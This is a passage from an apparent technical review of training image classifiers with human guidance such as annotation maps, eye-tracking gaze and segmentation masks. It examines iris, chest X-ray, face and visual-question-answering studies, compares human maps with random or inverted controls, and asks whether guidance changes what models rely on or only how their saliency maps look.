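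It is harder to say why the reaction times helped. The exit number is an integer, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. The second term, as written, therefore has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, the same defect as a list of the five most important regions. Its effect on training must depend on how the software handles this step. The times are also noisy measures of difficulty, since workers searched the row from left to right and would have taken longer to reach a picture at the far end. Training with the same times shuffled among the pictures would show whether the benefit comes from the difficulty of particular pictures.

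A loss can use reaction times without making the model reproduce them. *Guiding Machine Perception with Psychophysics* (2022) changes the cross-entropy penalty only for examples the model gets wrong, by an amount that depends on people's average reaction time for each example. This works with an ordinary single-exit network. The reaction-time penalty raised accuracy by 1.1% on average and was more useful than a similar penalty based on how often people answered correctly.

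## How much depends on whose guidance it is, and in what form?

CYBORG's gains with random noise in place of human maps may come from regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Any extra term in the loss can have this effect. To credit a gain to human knowledge, a researcher has to show that maps without that knowledge do worse.

### Substitutes for human maps

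Boyd and colleagues tried several substitutes. Random noise contains no information about the picture. An inverted map is bright wherever people marked nothing. A centred blob is a two-dimensional bell curve, brightest in the middle of every picture. An automatic segmentation mask, made by another network, covers the whole relevant area: the face without hair and neck, the iris without the pupil and eyelids, or the lungs and the space between them. The table gives the average AUC for DenseNet.

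| Map used in the loss | Iris attacks | Chest X-rays | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.528 |
| Human maps | 0.929 | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| Segmentation masks | 0.900 | 0.739 | 0.615 |
| Random noise | 0.889 | 0.699 | 0.559 |
| Centred blob | 0.848 | 0.726 | 0.754 |
| Inverted human maps | 0.823 | 0.444 | 0.460 |

The iris results are the clearest evidence that the content of the maps matters. Noise raised the AUC by only 0.008, compared with 0.048 for human maps, and inverted maps lowered it. The ranking was nearly the same for the other two networks. On X-rays, noise lowered the AUC for all three networks. Inverted maps reduced DenseNet's AUC to below 0.5, meaning it scored healthy patients higher than sick ones more than half the time.

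Human maps did less well on faces, where the blob beat them with all three networks, by between 0.026 and 0.040. Boyd and colleagues attribute this to having aligned and cropped every face, which put the eyes, nose and mouth near the centre, so the blob covered much the same area as the average human map. The blob still reflects human knowledge, since a developer has to know that the centre of an aligned face is informative, but it requires only one formula instead of thousands of drawings.

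A fixed blob at the centre helped little on irises and X-rays, because the useful evidence can be in a different place in each image. The centre of an iris image is also mostly pupil, which has none of the texture that distinguishes a real iris from a fake.

For faces, the effect of guidance also depended on the network. Inception's AUC was 0.555 with no guidance, 0.675 with noise alone and 0.704 with human maps, so noise alone produced about four fifths of the gain from human maps. Inverted maps raised the AUC from 0.526 to 0.554 with ResNet and from 0.555 to 0.662 with Inception. Boyd and colleagues write that inverted maps did worse than no guidance on every task, but their figures show this only for DenseNet on faces.

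Segmentation masks improved on labels alone in all nine combinations of task and network, but they never matched human maps. On irises, they gave between a third and 43% of the gain from human maps. Boyd and colleagues noticed that people marking faces had concentrated on the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and ears, so they made finer masks of those features. These gave between 76% and 81% of the gain from human maps on faces. The annotators had mostly contributed a general rule about which facial features to examine, which a program could apply once people had revealed it.

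None of these controls pairs real human maps with the wrong pictures. Shuffling the maps this way would keep their usual shape, size and position, and remove only what people had noticed about each picture. The difference in AUC between training with matched maps and training with shuffled ones would measure the value of annotating pictures one by one.

### When irrelevant cues work as well

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What sport is this?" If the answer to most such questions in the training data is "tennis", the model can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

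Two methods, HINT and SCR, use human cues to make models rely more on the picture. Both begin with the sensitivity of an answer *a* to an image region *i*:

$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_m \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{im}}$$

Here $v_{im}$ is the *m*-th number describing the region, and *P(a)* is the model's probability for the answer. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from the human ranking. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

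Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by eight to ten percentage points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human cues caused these gains. They reversed the importance scores, so that the regions people had ignored counted as most important. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

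| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Results with the four kinds of cue did not differ statistically significantly from one another, but each differed clearly from results with no cues. The models also tended to get the same questions right. HINT models trained with human cues and those trained with wrong cues were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

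Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the models forgetting some of the link between question types and common answers, which is misleading on VQA-CPv2. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. On VQAv2, a related dataset without the change in answers, HINT and SCR with human cues each lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

They then produced the same gain with no cues at all. Their loss simply penalised the model for giving a high score to any answer, right or wrong:

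$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a version of cross-entropy that scores each possible answer separately. *P* holds the model's scores for all answers, and *A* holds the correct ones. The second term compares the model's scores with a list of zeros. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the dataset gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

Human cues had some effect on how the models used the picture. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the greatest influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions. This was true of 29.76% of correct answers for HINT and 19.78% for SCR. Both figures were higher than with the wrong cues, but the improvement did not show in accuracy.

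Two later papers limit how far this result extends. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that tests of these methods use poor cues. In GQA, another question-answering dataset, the usual procedure counts an object as relevant if it overlaps the right place in the picture. This gives an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, while matching objects by meaning gives 2.6. If more than half of the supposedly relevant objects are irrelevant, human cues are partly random, and comparing them with fully random cues will show a smaller difference.

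The design of the loss also matters. *VisFIS* (2022) describes a method with four extra loss terms that does not improve accuracy when the supervision is random, mostly because of a sufficiency term. This term trains the model to answer correctly from the marked features with the others masked out. When the marks are random, the masking often hides the evidence the model needs, so the term penalises the model for failing at an impossible task. HINT and SCR only compare sensitivities, and a model can satisfy them without using the marked regions to find the answer.

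CYBORG does not fit the forgetting explanation well. Its networks reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images with human maps, so they were still fitting the labels, and inverted maps clearly hurt performance on irises and X-rays. Still, a gain on a shifted test is weak evidence that human knowledge helped unless the researchers also report the effect of wrong guidance. Few of the studies of guided training include that control.

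### Hand drawings and eye tracking

CYBORG's iris maps came from people who marked regions with a mouse. Dowling and colleagues compared these drawings with eye tracking on the same 765 images. They trained DenseNet-121 with a loss like CYBORG's and changed only the source of the maps.

Each experiment left one of seven attack types out of training and tested whether the network could separate that type from real eyes. The researchers set each network's threshold so that it rejected 1% of real eyes, then measured the share of attacks it accepted. The biometric standard calls this share the attack presentation classification error rate at a bona fide error rate of 1%. A network trained on 20,000 images that included every attack type accepted fewer than 1% of attacks. Networks trained on 765 images accepted an average of 77.8% of attacks of an unfamiliar type.

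They prepared four kinds of eye-tracking map, covering either the whole viewing period or only the viewer's first impression, with or without stray gaze points removed. They also made three versions of the drawings with different amounts of blur, one as concentrated as the gaze maps. The table shows the percentage of attacks accepted, averaged over 12 runs, for the best version of each.

| Attack type left out | No maps | Hand drawings | Eye tracking |
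|---|---|---|---|
| Printout | 55 | 64 | 19 |
| Diseased eye | 94 | 88 | 90 |
| Eye of a dead person | 83 | 87 | 89 |
| Computer-generated iris | 98 | 99 | 84 |
| Printout of an eye with a patterned lens | 23 | 25 | 39 |
| Patterned contact lens | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| Artificial eye | 99 | 100 | 63 |
| Average | 78 | 79 | 67 |

All four kinds of eye tracking lowered the average error by 8.2 to 10.6 percentage points. Segmentation masks and all three versions of the drawings raised it slightly. Removing stray gaze points helped with the first-impression maps but not the full recordings, so its value is unclear. Even the best networks accepted two thirds of unfamiliar attacks, far too many for a working scanner.

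Dowling and colleagues tested each attack type separately with Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming that the groups vary equally. The best eye-tracking version was significantly better than no maps on four types and significantly worse on none. The other three were each significantly better on three types. With 28 comparisons at the 5% level, chance would produce one or two significant results, and there were 13. The drawings did not significantly improve results on any type, and the most blurred version was significantly worse on one.

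These tests compare repeated training runs, so they show that retraining on the same images would probably give a similar result, but they are weaker evidence about kinds of attack beyond the seven tested. The best version's effect ranges from a 36-point reduction in error for printouts to a 16-point increase for printed eyes with patterned lenses. The average reduction is 10.6 points, with a standard error of about 7.4, so seven types are too few to establish an average benefit against attacks in general. The researchers' pooled estimates are similarly uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.93 for the best eye-tracking version and 0.54 to 1.05 for training without maps, and the second interval includes impossible error rates above 1.

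The drawings came from untrained volunteers, while the eye-tracking participants were a mixture of experts and non-experts, so expertise could also explain part of gaze's advantage. Tracking the eyes of the same people as they draw would remove this doubt.

### Why the drawings helped in one study and not in the other

The drawings that did not improve results for Dowling and colleagues had clearly helped DenseNet in the CYBORG study. The instructions to annotators cannot explain this difference, because they were the same in both studies. Dowling and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the instructions may have made the drawings less useful. The minimum of five regions may have led some annotators to mark unimportant ones, while others may have needed more than five or left out subtle textures.

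Several things did change:

- **The images.** Boyd and colleagues cropped each picture to the iris and shrank it to 224×224 pixels. Dowling and colleagues used full-size images, which change both the detail available to the network and the grid on which the loss compares the maps.
- **The test.** In the CYBORG study, most of the attack types in the test also appeared in training. Dowling and colleagues tested only types that did not.
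- **The error measure.** AUC counts every pair of a real eye and an attack. The 1% threshold depends on the few real eyes that look most like attacks, so with 200 real eyes in a test, the two most suspicious ones would set it. Guidance can improve the ranking of most images without moving those two.
- **The settings.** Boyd and colleagues tuned the map penalty and its weight, and for DenseNet on irises they chose the average absolute difference between the maps. Dowling and colleagues used the mean squared difference throughout, which may have suited gaze maps better than drawings.

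Segmentation masks followed the same pattern as the drawings. They raised DenseNet's AUC on irises in the CYBORG study but failed to help in the later one. This suggests that the later failure came more from the set-up than from a defect in the drawings, although no experiment has varied these four factors one at a time.

Much of the apparent benefit of blurring in the earlier study came from a weak baseline, so the study is weaker evidence against the second factor than it seems. The same drawings helped in all seven of its experiments with unfamiliar attacks, but Boyd and colleagues later reported that the evenly blurred copies used in the unguided training had made that network worse. When they reran the guided blur to compare it with networks trained on ordinary images, it reached an AUC on the competition images of 0.890 for DenseNet, 0.891 for ResNet and 0.883 for Inception, only 0.006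 to 0.009 above training on labels alone.

### Pretrained models without human maps

Dowling and colleagues also compared guidance with three foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images for use in many tasks. They left these models unchanged, used each one to convert the iris images into lists of numbers, and trained three kinds of small classifier on those numbers. Only three of the nine combinations beat the unguided DenseNet on average, and none by more than about one percentage point.

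The individual results behind these averages vary widely. The combination of SigLIP2 and a small convolutional classifier cut the error on diseased eyes from 94% to 56%, while no human map brought it below 88%. But on both kinds of printout, the error rose by 24 to 70 points for all nine combinations. Two combinations were significantly better than DenseNet on five attack types and significantly worse on the other two.

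The comparison may underestimate or overestimate the foundation models. Dowling and colleagues chose not to fine-tune them on iris images, which might have improved them. They also could not rule out that the models' original training data included some of the test images, which would make the attacks more familiar than they seem.

### One expert or several

Most studies treat gaze as a single expert signal, taken from one reader or averaged over several. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the choice of reader matters. An eye tracker recorded five radiologists and three trainee radiologists (residents) as they each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months.

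The researchers turned each reading into a map that was brighter where the expert had looked longer, and multiplied the X-ray by it, so unviewed areas became black. Nine readings of one X-ray gave nine different training images. The researchers first trained a network on these images, then froze all of it except the final classifier, which they retrained on the 80 original X-rays, so the finished network did not need gaze data.

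The task was to grade lung disease from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) in 2,897 other X-rays, and the main measure was macro F1. For each grade, F1 combines precision (the share of X-rays given that grade that really have it) and recall (the share of X-rays with that grade that the network finds).

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If half of the X-rays that the network grades "severe" are severe, and it finds a quarter of all severe cases, its F1 for that grade is 0.25/0.75, or about 33%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

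The table gives averages over seven network designs and ten training runs of each. The last two columns show the AUC for telling normal from abnormal X-rays in two outside collections, without further training.

| Gaze used in training | Blacked-out images | Macro F1 (%) | AUC, SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | AUC, MIMIC-Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.2 | 0.688 | 0.674 |
| One reader (average of eight) | about 711 | 33.0 | 0.688 | 0.660 |
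| Three residents | 2,120 | 37.0 | 0.707 | 0.670 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | 36.5 | 0.708 | 0.665 |
| Four radiologists, one resident | 3,541 | 36.5 | 0.712 | 0.669 |
| All eight | 5,685 | 38.6 | 0.730 | 0.682 |

Every panel raised macro F1 significantly, by 5.3 to 7.5 points. No single reader raised it significantly, although two of the eight significantly raised the AUC on the main X-rays. The gain from three residents was 78% of the gain from all eight readers. The residents did at least as well as the five radiologists, so seniority made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because there was only one panel of each kind.

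Panels may have an advantage because a single reader's map leaves out much of the image. On average, one reader's map kept 20.6% of the image. The maps of two readers had a Jaccard index of 0.41, so the area both had viewed was 41% of the area that either had viewed. The pooled maps of all eight readers covered 45.1% of the image. Evidence that one reader's map blacked out could therefore remain visible in another's.

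The comparison with no gaze is less reliable because Kittisut and colleagues trained the two kinds of network differently. They trained only the final classifier on the 80 X-rays when they didn't use gaze, but first retrained the whole network when they did. They acknowledge that the gains combine the effects of gaze and extra training. A fair control would retrain the whole network on X-rays with random areas blacked out, which would also show whether gaze matters here any more than human cues did for HINT and SCR.

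The comparison between one reader and several avoids this problem, since all of those networks went through both stages. But panels also supplied more training images than single readers. Kittisut and colleagues note that the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the three residents and yielded a slightly smaller gain, so the number of images cannot fully explain the results. It could still explain the improvement from about 700 images to 2,000, if further images add little after that. A test in which a panel of three supplied the same total number of images as one reader would show whether it does.

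The benefit varied with the type of network and the hospital. Gaze from all eight readers raised macro F1 by 7.8 to 14.8 points in the five convolutional networks. It made almost no difference to Swin, a transformer, and lowered the other transformer's score from 24.5% to 17.1%. All four panels improved the AUC on SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA, but none changed it significantly on MIMIC-Eye, where single readers lowered it on average. The radiologist whose gaze helped most on the main X-rays ranked last of the eight on both outside collections, so a developer could not have used the main results to pick the best reader for those collections.

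### What the maps cost

For the iris study, 150 people each annotated about 27 images, producing roughly 4,050 drawings. Based on Boyd and colleagues' estimate of what the usable images were worth, the drawings replaced 1,100 to 1,200 extra labelled images, which is more than three drawings for each image saved.

For the face images, 363 online workers made 10,750 annotations to produce 1,821 usable images, and the centred blob then did better at no cost. It makes sense to try a blob and a segmentation mask before paying people to draw annotations.

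Gaze recorded during routine work, as in the CYBORG study, is cheaper to collect. Five radiologists supplied that study's gaze data, but only 109 of the roughly 3,000 X-rays in the collection were read by all five. A varied group of experts may therefore be useful even if each reads different images. Kittisut and colleagues' design used up to 5,760 expert readings of 80 X-rays. This suited a comparison of readers, but a hospital with the same amount of expert time might gain more by recording a single reading of each of thousands of X-rays.

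A model trained on a limited set of human maps can also imitate the annotators, producing maps for as many further images as the developer wants. Crum, Boyd and colleagues explored this idea in *Teaching AI to Teach* (2023). Dowling and colleagues consider eye-tracking data the best for such models to imitate, because the gaze maps in their study outperformed the drawings.

Maps from a model that imitates human ones take almost no effort to produce per image, but they need to pass the same tests as human maps. If the model has learned only that people look at the middle of a face, a blob placed there would work as well. The model's mistakes are also harder to notice, because nobody examined the individual images.

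### Mistakes that people pass on

A guided model can be more accurate than the people who guided it. The iris annotators often failed to recognise real eyes, but the network trained with their drawings rejected far fewer real eyes than they did. The labels came from the datasets, and the annotators affected only which parts of the image the network could easily use.

People's guidance limits the evidence that the network uses. If nobody marked a helpful detail, CYBORG's loss only discourages the network from using it, whereas blacking it out removes it altogether. The result for diseased eyes suggests that such details exist, since SigLIP2 found evidence in the images that neither drawings nor gaze had helped DenseNet find.

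Different forms of guidance also pass on different mistakes. Eye-tracking research cited by Kittisut and colleagues found that radiologists sometimes miss a lung nodule because they never look at it, and sometimes because they look at it and dismiss it. A gaze map still highlights a dismissed nodule, so a network with the correct label can learn from it, whereas a drawing by the same radiologist would leave it out. If the radiologist never looked at the nodule, both forms leave it out, and blacking out the unviewed areas produces a training image that is labelled as diseased but doesn't show the disease.

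Kittisut and colleagues excluded readings with recording faults or incomplete sessions, but not those in which the expert chose the wrong grade. A mistaken reading could therefore still decide which parts of an X-ray the network saw. If one reader missed an area, others in the panel may have viewed it, but when all eight overlook the same sign, pooling their gaze removes it from every copy of the X-ray.

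Expert disagreement also limits how well anyone can measure the result. On the four-grade scale, two readers choose the same grade for only 60% to 80% of X-rays. The reference label is the median grade, which for a borderline case depends partly on who read it. A network could grade such an X-ray as sensibly as any radiologist and still get a lower score, whether its guidance came from one expert or eight.

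## Does guidance change what a model relies on, or only how its explanations look?

A guided network's saliency maps usually resemble human maps more closely than an unguided network's do. The network may now base its answers on the regions people marked, or training may have changed the maps without much changing what determines the answers. An explanation loss falls in both cases, so a low final loss doesn't show which happened.

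### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well a model's explanation agrees with a human's. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what actually drives the model's output.

Suppose a pneumonia model bases its answers on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. A saliency map that highlights the token is faithful, because covering the token would change the answer, but a radiologist would find it implausible. A map of the same model that highlights the lungs would be plausible but unfaithful, because covering the lungs would barely affect the answer.

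Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing the model's explanation map with a human one. To measure faithfulness, they need to experiment on the model, for example by removing the highlighted region and recording how the output changes.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Given a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, and the outline can pass for an explanation of why a network answered "bird", although it was made without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some widely used saliency methods produce pictures strikingly similar to an edge detector's, and proposed two tests for such methods.

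One test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the map with the original after each step. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned ought to change. The other test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If maps of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled, they could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

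Input gradients and Grad-CAM, a form of class activation map (CAM) that works with more kinds of network, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The signs of the values changed almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird remained visible for several more steps. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a partly random network for a real explanation.

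Adebayo and colleagues traced the outlines to the way convolutional networks are built. In a network with one 3×3 filter, the gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

Here *s* is the output, the nine numbers $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights, and *a* is 1 wherever the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an area of even brightness, the nearby values of *a* are all the same, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge, some of these values are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient changes. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the weights are random.

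This matters for training because an explanation loss can affect the weights only through the explanation. If a map stays the same whatever the weights are, changing them cannot lower the loss, and the human guidance has no effect. The main losses described earlier avoid this problem because they use input gradients or, in CYBORG's case, the CAM. For CYBORG's networks, the CAM equals the Grad-CAM map apart from scale and the removal of negative values.

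Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what drives the output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the weight test a necessary condition for even the simplest explanation method, and researchers still apply it to new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The networks that Adebayo and colleagues tested had learned from labels alone, so their results do not show whether a map remains faithful after training has adjusted the weights to shape that map.

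### Clothes with planted shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this by measuring models' behaviour and explanations separately. They pasted small pictures of clothing from ten classes onto photographs of animals and vehicles, varying the size, angle and position of each item. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Another version of the data had no shortcut.

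Each training set had 20,000 images. One test set of 5,000 images kept the link between shortcut and class, and another of the same size assigned the shortcuts at random. The second set was the shifted test. The researchers trained a convolutional network (ResNet18) from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. They added one of four terms to the loss, all taken from *VisFIS*, and used the exact outline of the clothing as the guidance signal:

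- **Sufficiency** penalises wrong answers on a copy of the image in which a uniform colour replaces everything except the clothing.
- **Uncertainty** covers up the clothing and penalises the network unless it gives all ten classes the same probability.
- **Invariance** penalises the share of the input-gradient map that lies outside the clothing.
- **Alignment** penalises differences in pattern between the gradient map and the outline.

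Sufficiency and uncertainty are loss terms, but they depend only on the network's answers to altered images, so they amount to guidance through the inputs. Invariance and alignment are explanation losses.

Accuracy on the shifted test was one of four measures. The second, foreground preference, was each network's accuracy on images that contained only the clothing minus its accuracy on images that contained only the shortcut. A network that gets 60% of the clothing images and 45% of the shortcut images right has a foreground preference of 15 percentage points.

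They measured plausibility mainly by importance mass, the share of the map's total value that falls on the clothing. If a map has four pixels with values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the clothing covers the last two, the importance mass is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

Their measure of faithfulness was the Decaying Degradation Score, which tests whether the pixels that a map ranks highest really matter most to the network. The program replaces the pixels in *n* steps, once starting with the brightest parts of the map and once with the darkest, and checks after each step whether the network still gives its original answer:

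$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the answer stays the same through the first *i* steps when the brightest parts are removed first, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is the same for the opposite order. The weights $w_i$ shrink from step to step, so early changes count most. Suppose there are four steps, and the answer changes at the second step when the brightest parts are removed first and at the fourth when the darkest are. Then *M* is (1, 0, 0, 0), *L* is (1, 1, 1, 0), and the score is 0.42 + 0.13, or about 0.55. A faithful map gets a high score because removing its brightest parts changes the answer sooner than removing its darkest parts.

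### What changed and what did not

The unguided networks used the shortcuts. As the link between the shortcuts and the class grew stronger, the networks' accuracy rose on the familiar test and fell on the shifted one.

The sufficiency objective improved behaviour most, with average gains on the shifted test of up to 4.8 percentage points. It worked best against the coloured square and backgrounds strongly linked to the class. For these shortcuts, it also made ResNet18 rely more on the clothing and less on the shortcut. It helped less against the tint, because the tint also colours the clothing and so remains when everything else is removed. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. Without a shortcut, none of the objectives made a notable difference.

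The explanation losses mainly changed the explanations. Invariance and alignment raised average importance mass by up to 14 points but accuracy on the shifted test by at most 1.6 points.

The gains in plausibility were clearest for input gradients and two closely related methods. They were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which remove parts of the image and record how the output changes. If the networks had come to rely much more on the clothing, these three methods should have shown it too.

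Neither kind of guidance reliably made explanations more faithful. When the background matched the class in 95% of the training images, sufficiency improved ResNet18's accuracy and foreground preference, but its faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. With the coloured square at 95%, combining all four terms made ResNet18 more accurate on the shifted test, better from the clothing alone and worse from the square alone. Its maps moved towards the clothing but became less faithful.

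Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance changed the maps more than the network's behaviour. The unguided network's maps were faithful because they highlighted the square, which the network was using. The guided network still responded to the square to some extent, but its maps showed this less clearly.

The fall in the score might also be partly an artefact. The score is computed by replacing pixels with a uniform colour, and sufficiency trains the network on images with large areas of that colour. Such a network may keep its answer for longer as relevant pixels are replaced, which would lower the score. A second version of the score, which adds random noise instead, led to similar conclusions, so this artefact is unlikely to be the full explanation.

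The reported accuracy gains are probably too high. The researchers tried five values of λ, the weight of the guidance. According to the main text and captions, they reported the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test, though an appendix mentions tuning on validation data. The best of five slightly noisy results can look like an improvement even when guidance does nothing. All four objectives had this advantage over the unguided network, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

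The test may also have applied the explanation losses too weakly. The largest λ was 1, and the invariance term was often smaller than the classification loss, sometimes by a factor of 100. Ross and colleagues, who kept the two terms roughly equal, mostly needed a λ of 1,000. Dembinsky and colleagues considered their range sufficient because small values of λ already changed the maps and larger ones added little. But a larger λ might still have changed the models' behaviour, even if the maps had stopped changing.

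### Better maps on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays provide a less artificial test. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) set out to confirm that networks which generalise well have saliency maps that highlight the right parts of the image. They built two tasks with a misleading link between disease and another property of the image. In one, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one of two X-ray collections. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed from the same direction, either front or back. The test data reversed both links.

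The researchers compared five kinds of guidance, each of which used a mask showing the relevant part of the image. One shuffled the pixels outside the mask in every training image. ActDiff kept the original images but penalised the network when its internal values changed after such shuffling:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

Here *o* is the list of values in one of the network's last layers. The adversarial method had a similar aim. A second network learned to detect from the first network's internal values whether the pixels outside the mask were shuffled, and the first network learned to prevent this. GradMask and the penalty from Ross and colleagues both discourage large input gradients outside the mask.

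The table gives results on the reversed test data, averaged over ten training runs. Overlap is the area that the mask and the brightest part of the gradient map share, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
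| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The pneumonia network trained on labels alone had an AUC far below 0.5 because it had learned to associate the disease with the direction of the X-ray, and the test data reversed that association. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, although its maps overlapped slightly less with the mask. GradMask produced the best maps for pneumonia but ranked patients no better than chance. For enlarged hearts, shuffling gave the highest AUC but slightly worse maps than training on labels alone, while ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap. Across all the training runs on X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no relation between AUC and overlap.

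They did find one in a toy dataset, where the network had to count crosses and a box in a corner indicated the answer. The results may differ because the box was separate from the crosses, whereas differences between hospitals or viewing directions affect much of an X-ray. A mask doesn't stop the network from using a shortcut inside the marked region. A convolutional network also applies the same filters across the whole image, so a filter it learns inside the region can respond to a similar pattern outside it.

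The overlap figures are imperfect evidence, however. For enlarged hearts, the mask was only a circle that excluded the edges of the image, so good overlap did not mean the network was using the heart. For pneumonia, overlap was low with every method. The researchers also chose their settings using validation data in which the misleading link was reversed, as it was in the test data. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no such data, so the AUC gains are probably larger than they would be in practice.

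A newer study shows that a gain in plausibility can be mistaken for a gain in faithfulness. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 networks to detect seven conditions in chest X-rays, using seven explanation losses, four loss weights and a baseline trained only on labels. Their loss penalised bright areas of the Grad-CAM map outside boxes that radiologists had drawn. The guided maps became more concentrated, while accuracy stayed about level, though in one example its peak was about 1% lower than without guidance. Faruqui and Dubey call the improvement in the maps "spatial faithfulness", but they measured overlap with the radiologists' boxes, which is plausibility.

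The improvement in overlap was uneven. As the weight of the explanation loss rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the map's total brightness fell inside the boxes, but a smaller share of its brightest half did, even though the loss was designed to increase the second share. The loss may not have worked as intended, because it counts the pixels above a threshold, and such a count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

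The networks may have changed which evidence they use even though their accuracy stayed the same. The test X-rays came from the same collection as the training ones, and on such images a network that stops using a shortcut may lose as much accuracy as it gains from better evidence. Without a test on X-rays that differ from the training collection, the accuracy result cannot establish whether the networks' behaviour changed.

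### Why the loss worked better on irises

In Dembinsky and colleagues' study, guidance through the inputs changed behaviour more than explanation losses did. Boyd and colleagues found the opposite with iris images. Using the same annotated images, CYBORG's loss gave an AUC of 0.917 to 0.929, depending on the network, while blurring the regions people had ignored gave 0.883 to 0.891.

Unequal tuning accounts for between a sixth and a half of this gap. Boyd and colleagues tried 100 combinations of loss settings for each network but reran the blurring as originally designed. With the single setting they recommend for new tasks, CYBORG reached 0.905 to 0.916, still 0.021 to 0.025 better than blurring.

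The two studies also altered the inputs in different ways. Sufficiency trains the network on both the original image and a copy that shows only the clothing. The iris network trained only on blurred images, and the mismatch with the sharp test images may have hurt its performance. Adding the sharp originals to its training data would test that.

The quality of the guidance probably also matters. The outlines of the clothing were exact and contained everything the network needed, so removing the rest did not hurt performance. The iris drawings show only what untrained people noticed, and any texture they missed stays in the image under CYBORG's loss. The X-ray results in Viviano and colleagues' study also suggest this. When the pneumonia data had no misleading link, shuffling the pixels outside the mask lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, while GradMask and the penalty from Ross and colleagues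 left it at 0.75.

Removing evidence also requires that the shortcut be separable from the real evidence. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses what happens when it isn't. If a linear model has one genuine feature and one shortcut that always have the same value in training, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights is the same whether the genuine feature or the shortcut gets all the weight, so training may put it all on the shortcut. A penalty on squared weights is smallest when each gets half, which weakens both the shortcut and the genuine feature. These penalties don't use human marks showing where the shortcut is, so the comparison with guided training is loose. But outlining the clothing doesn't help against a tint either, because the tint and the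 clothing occupy the same pixels.

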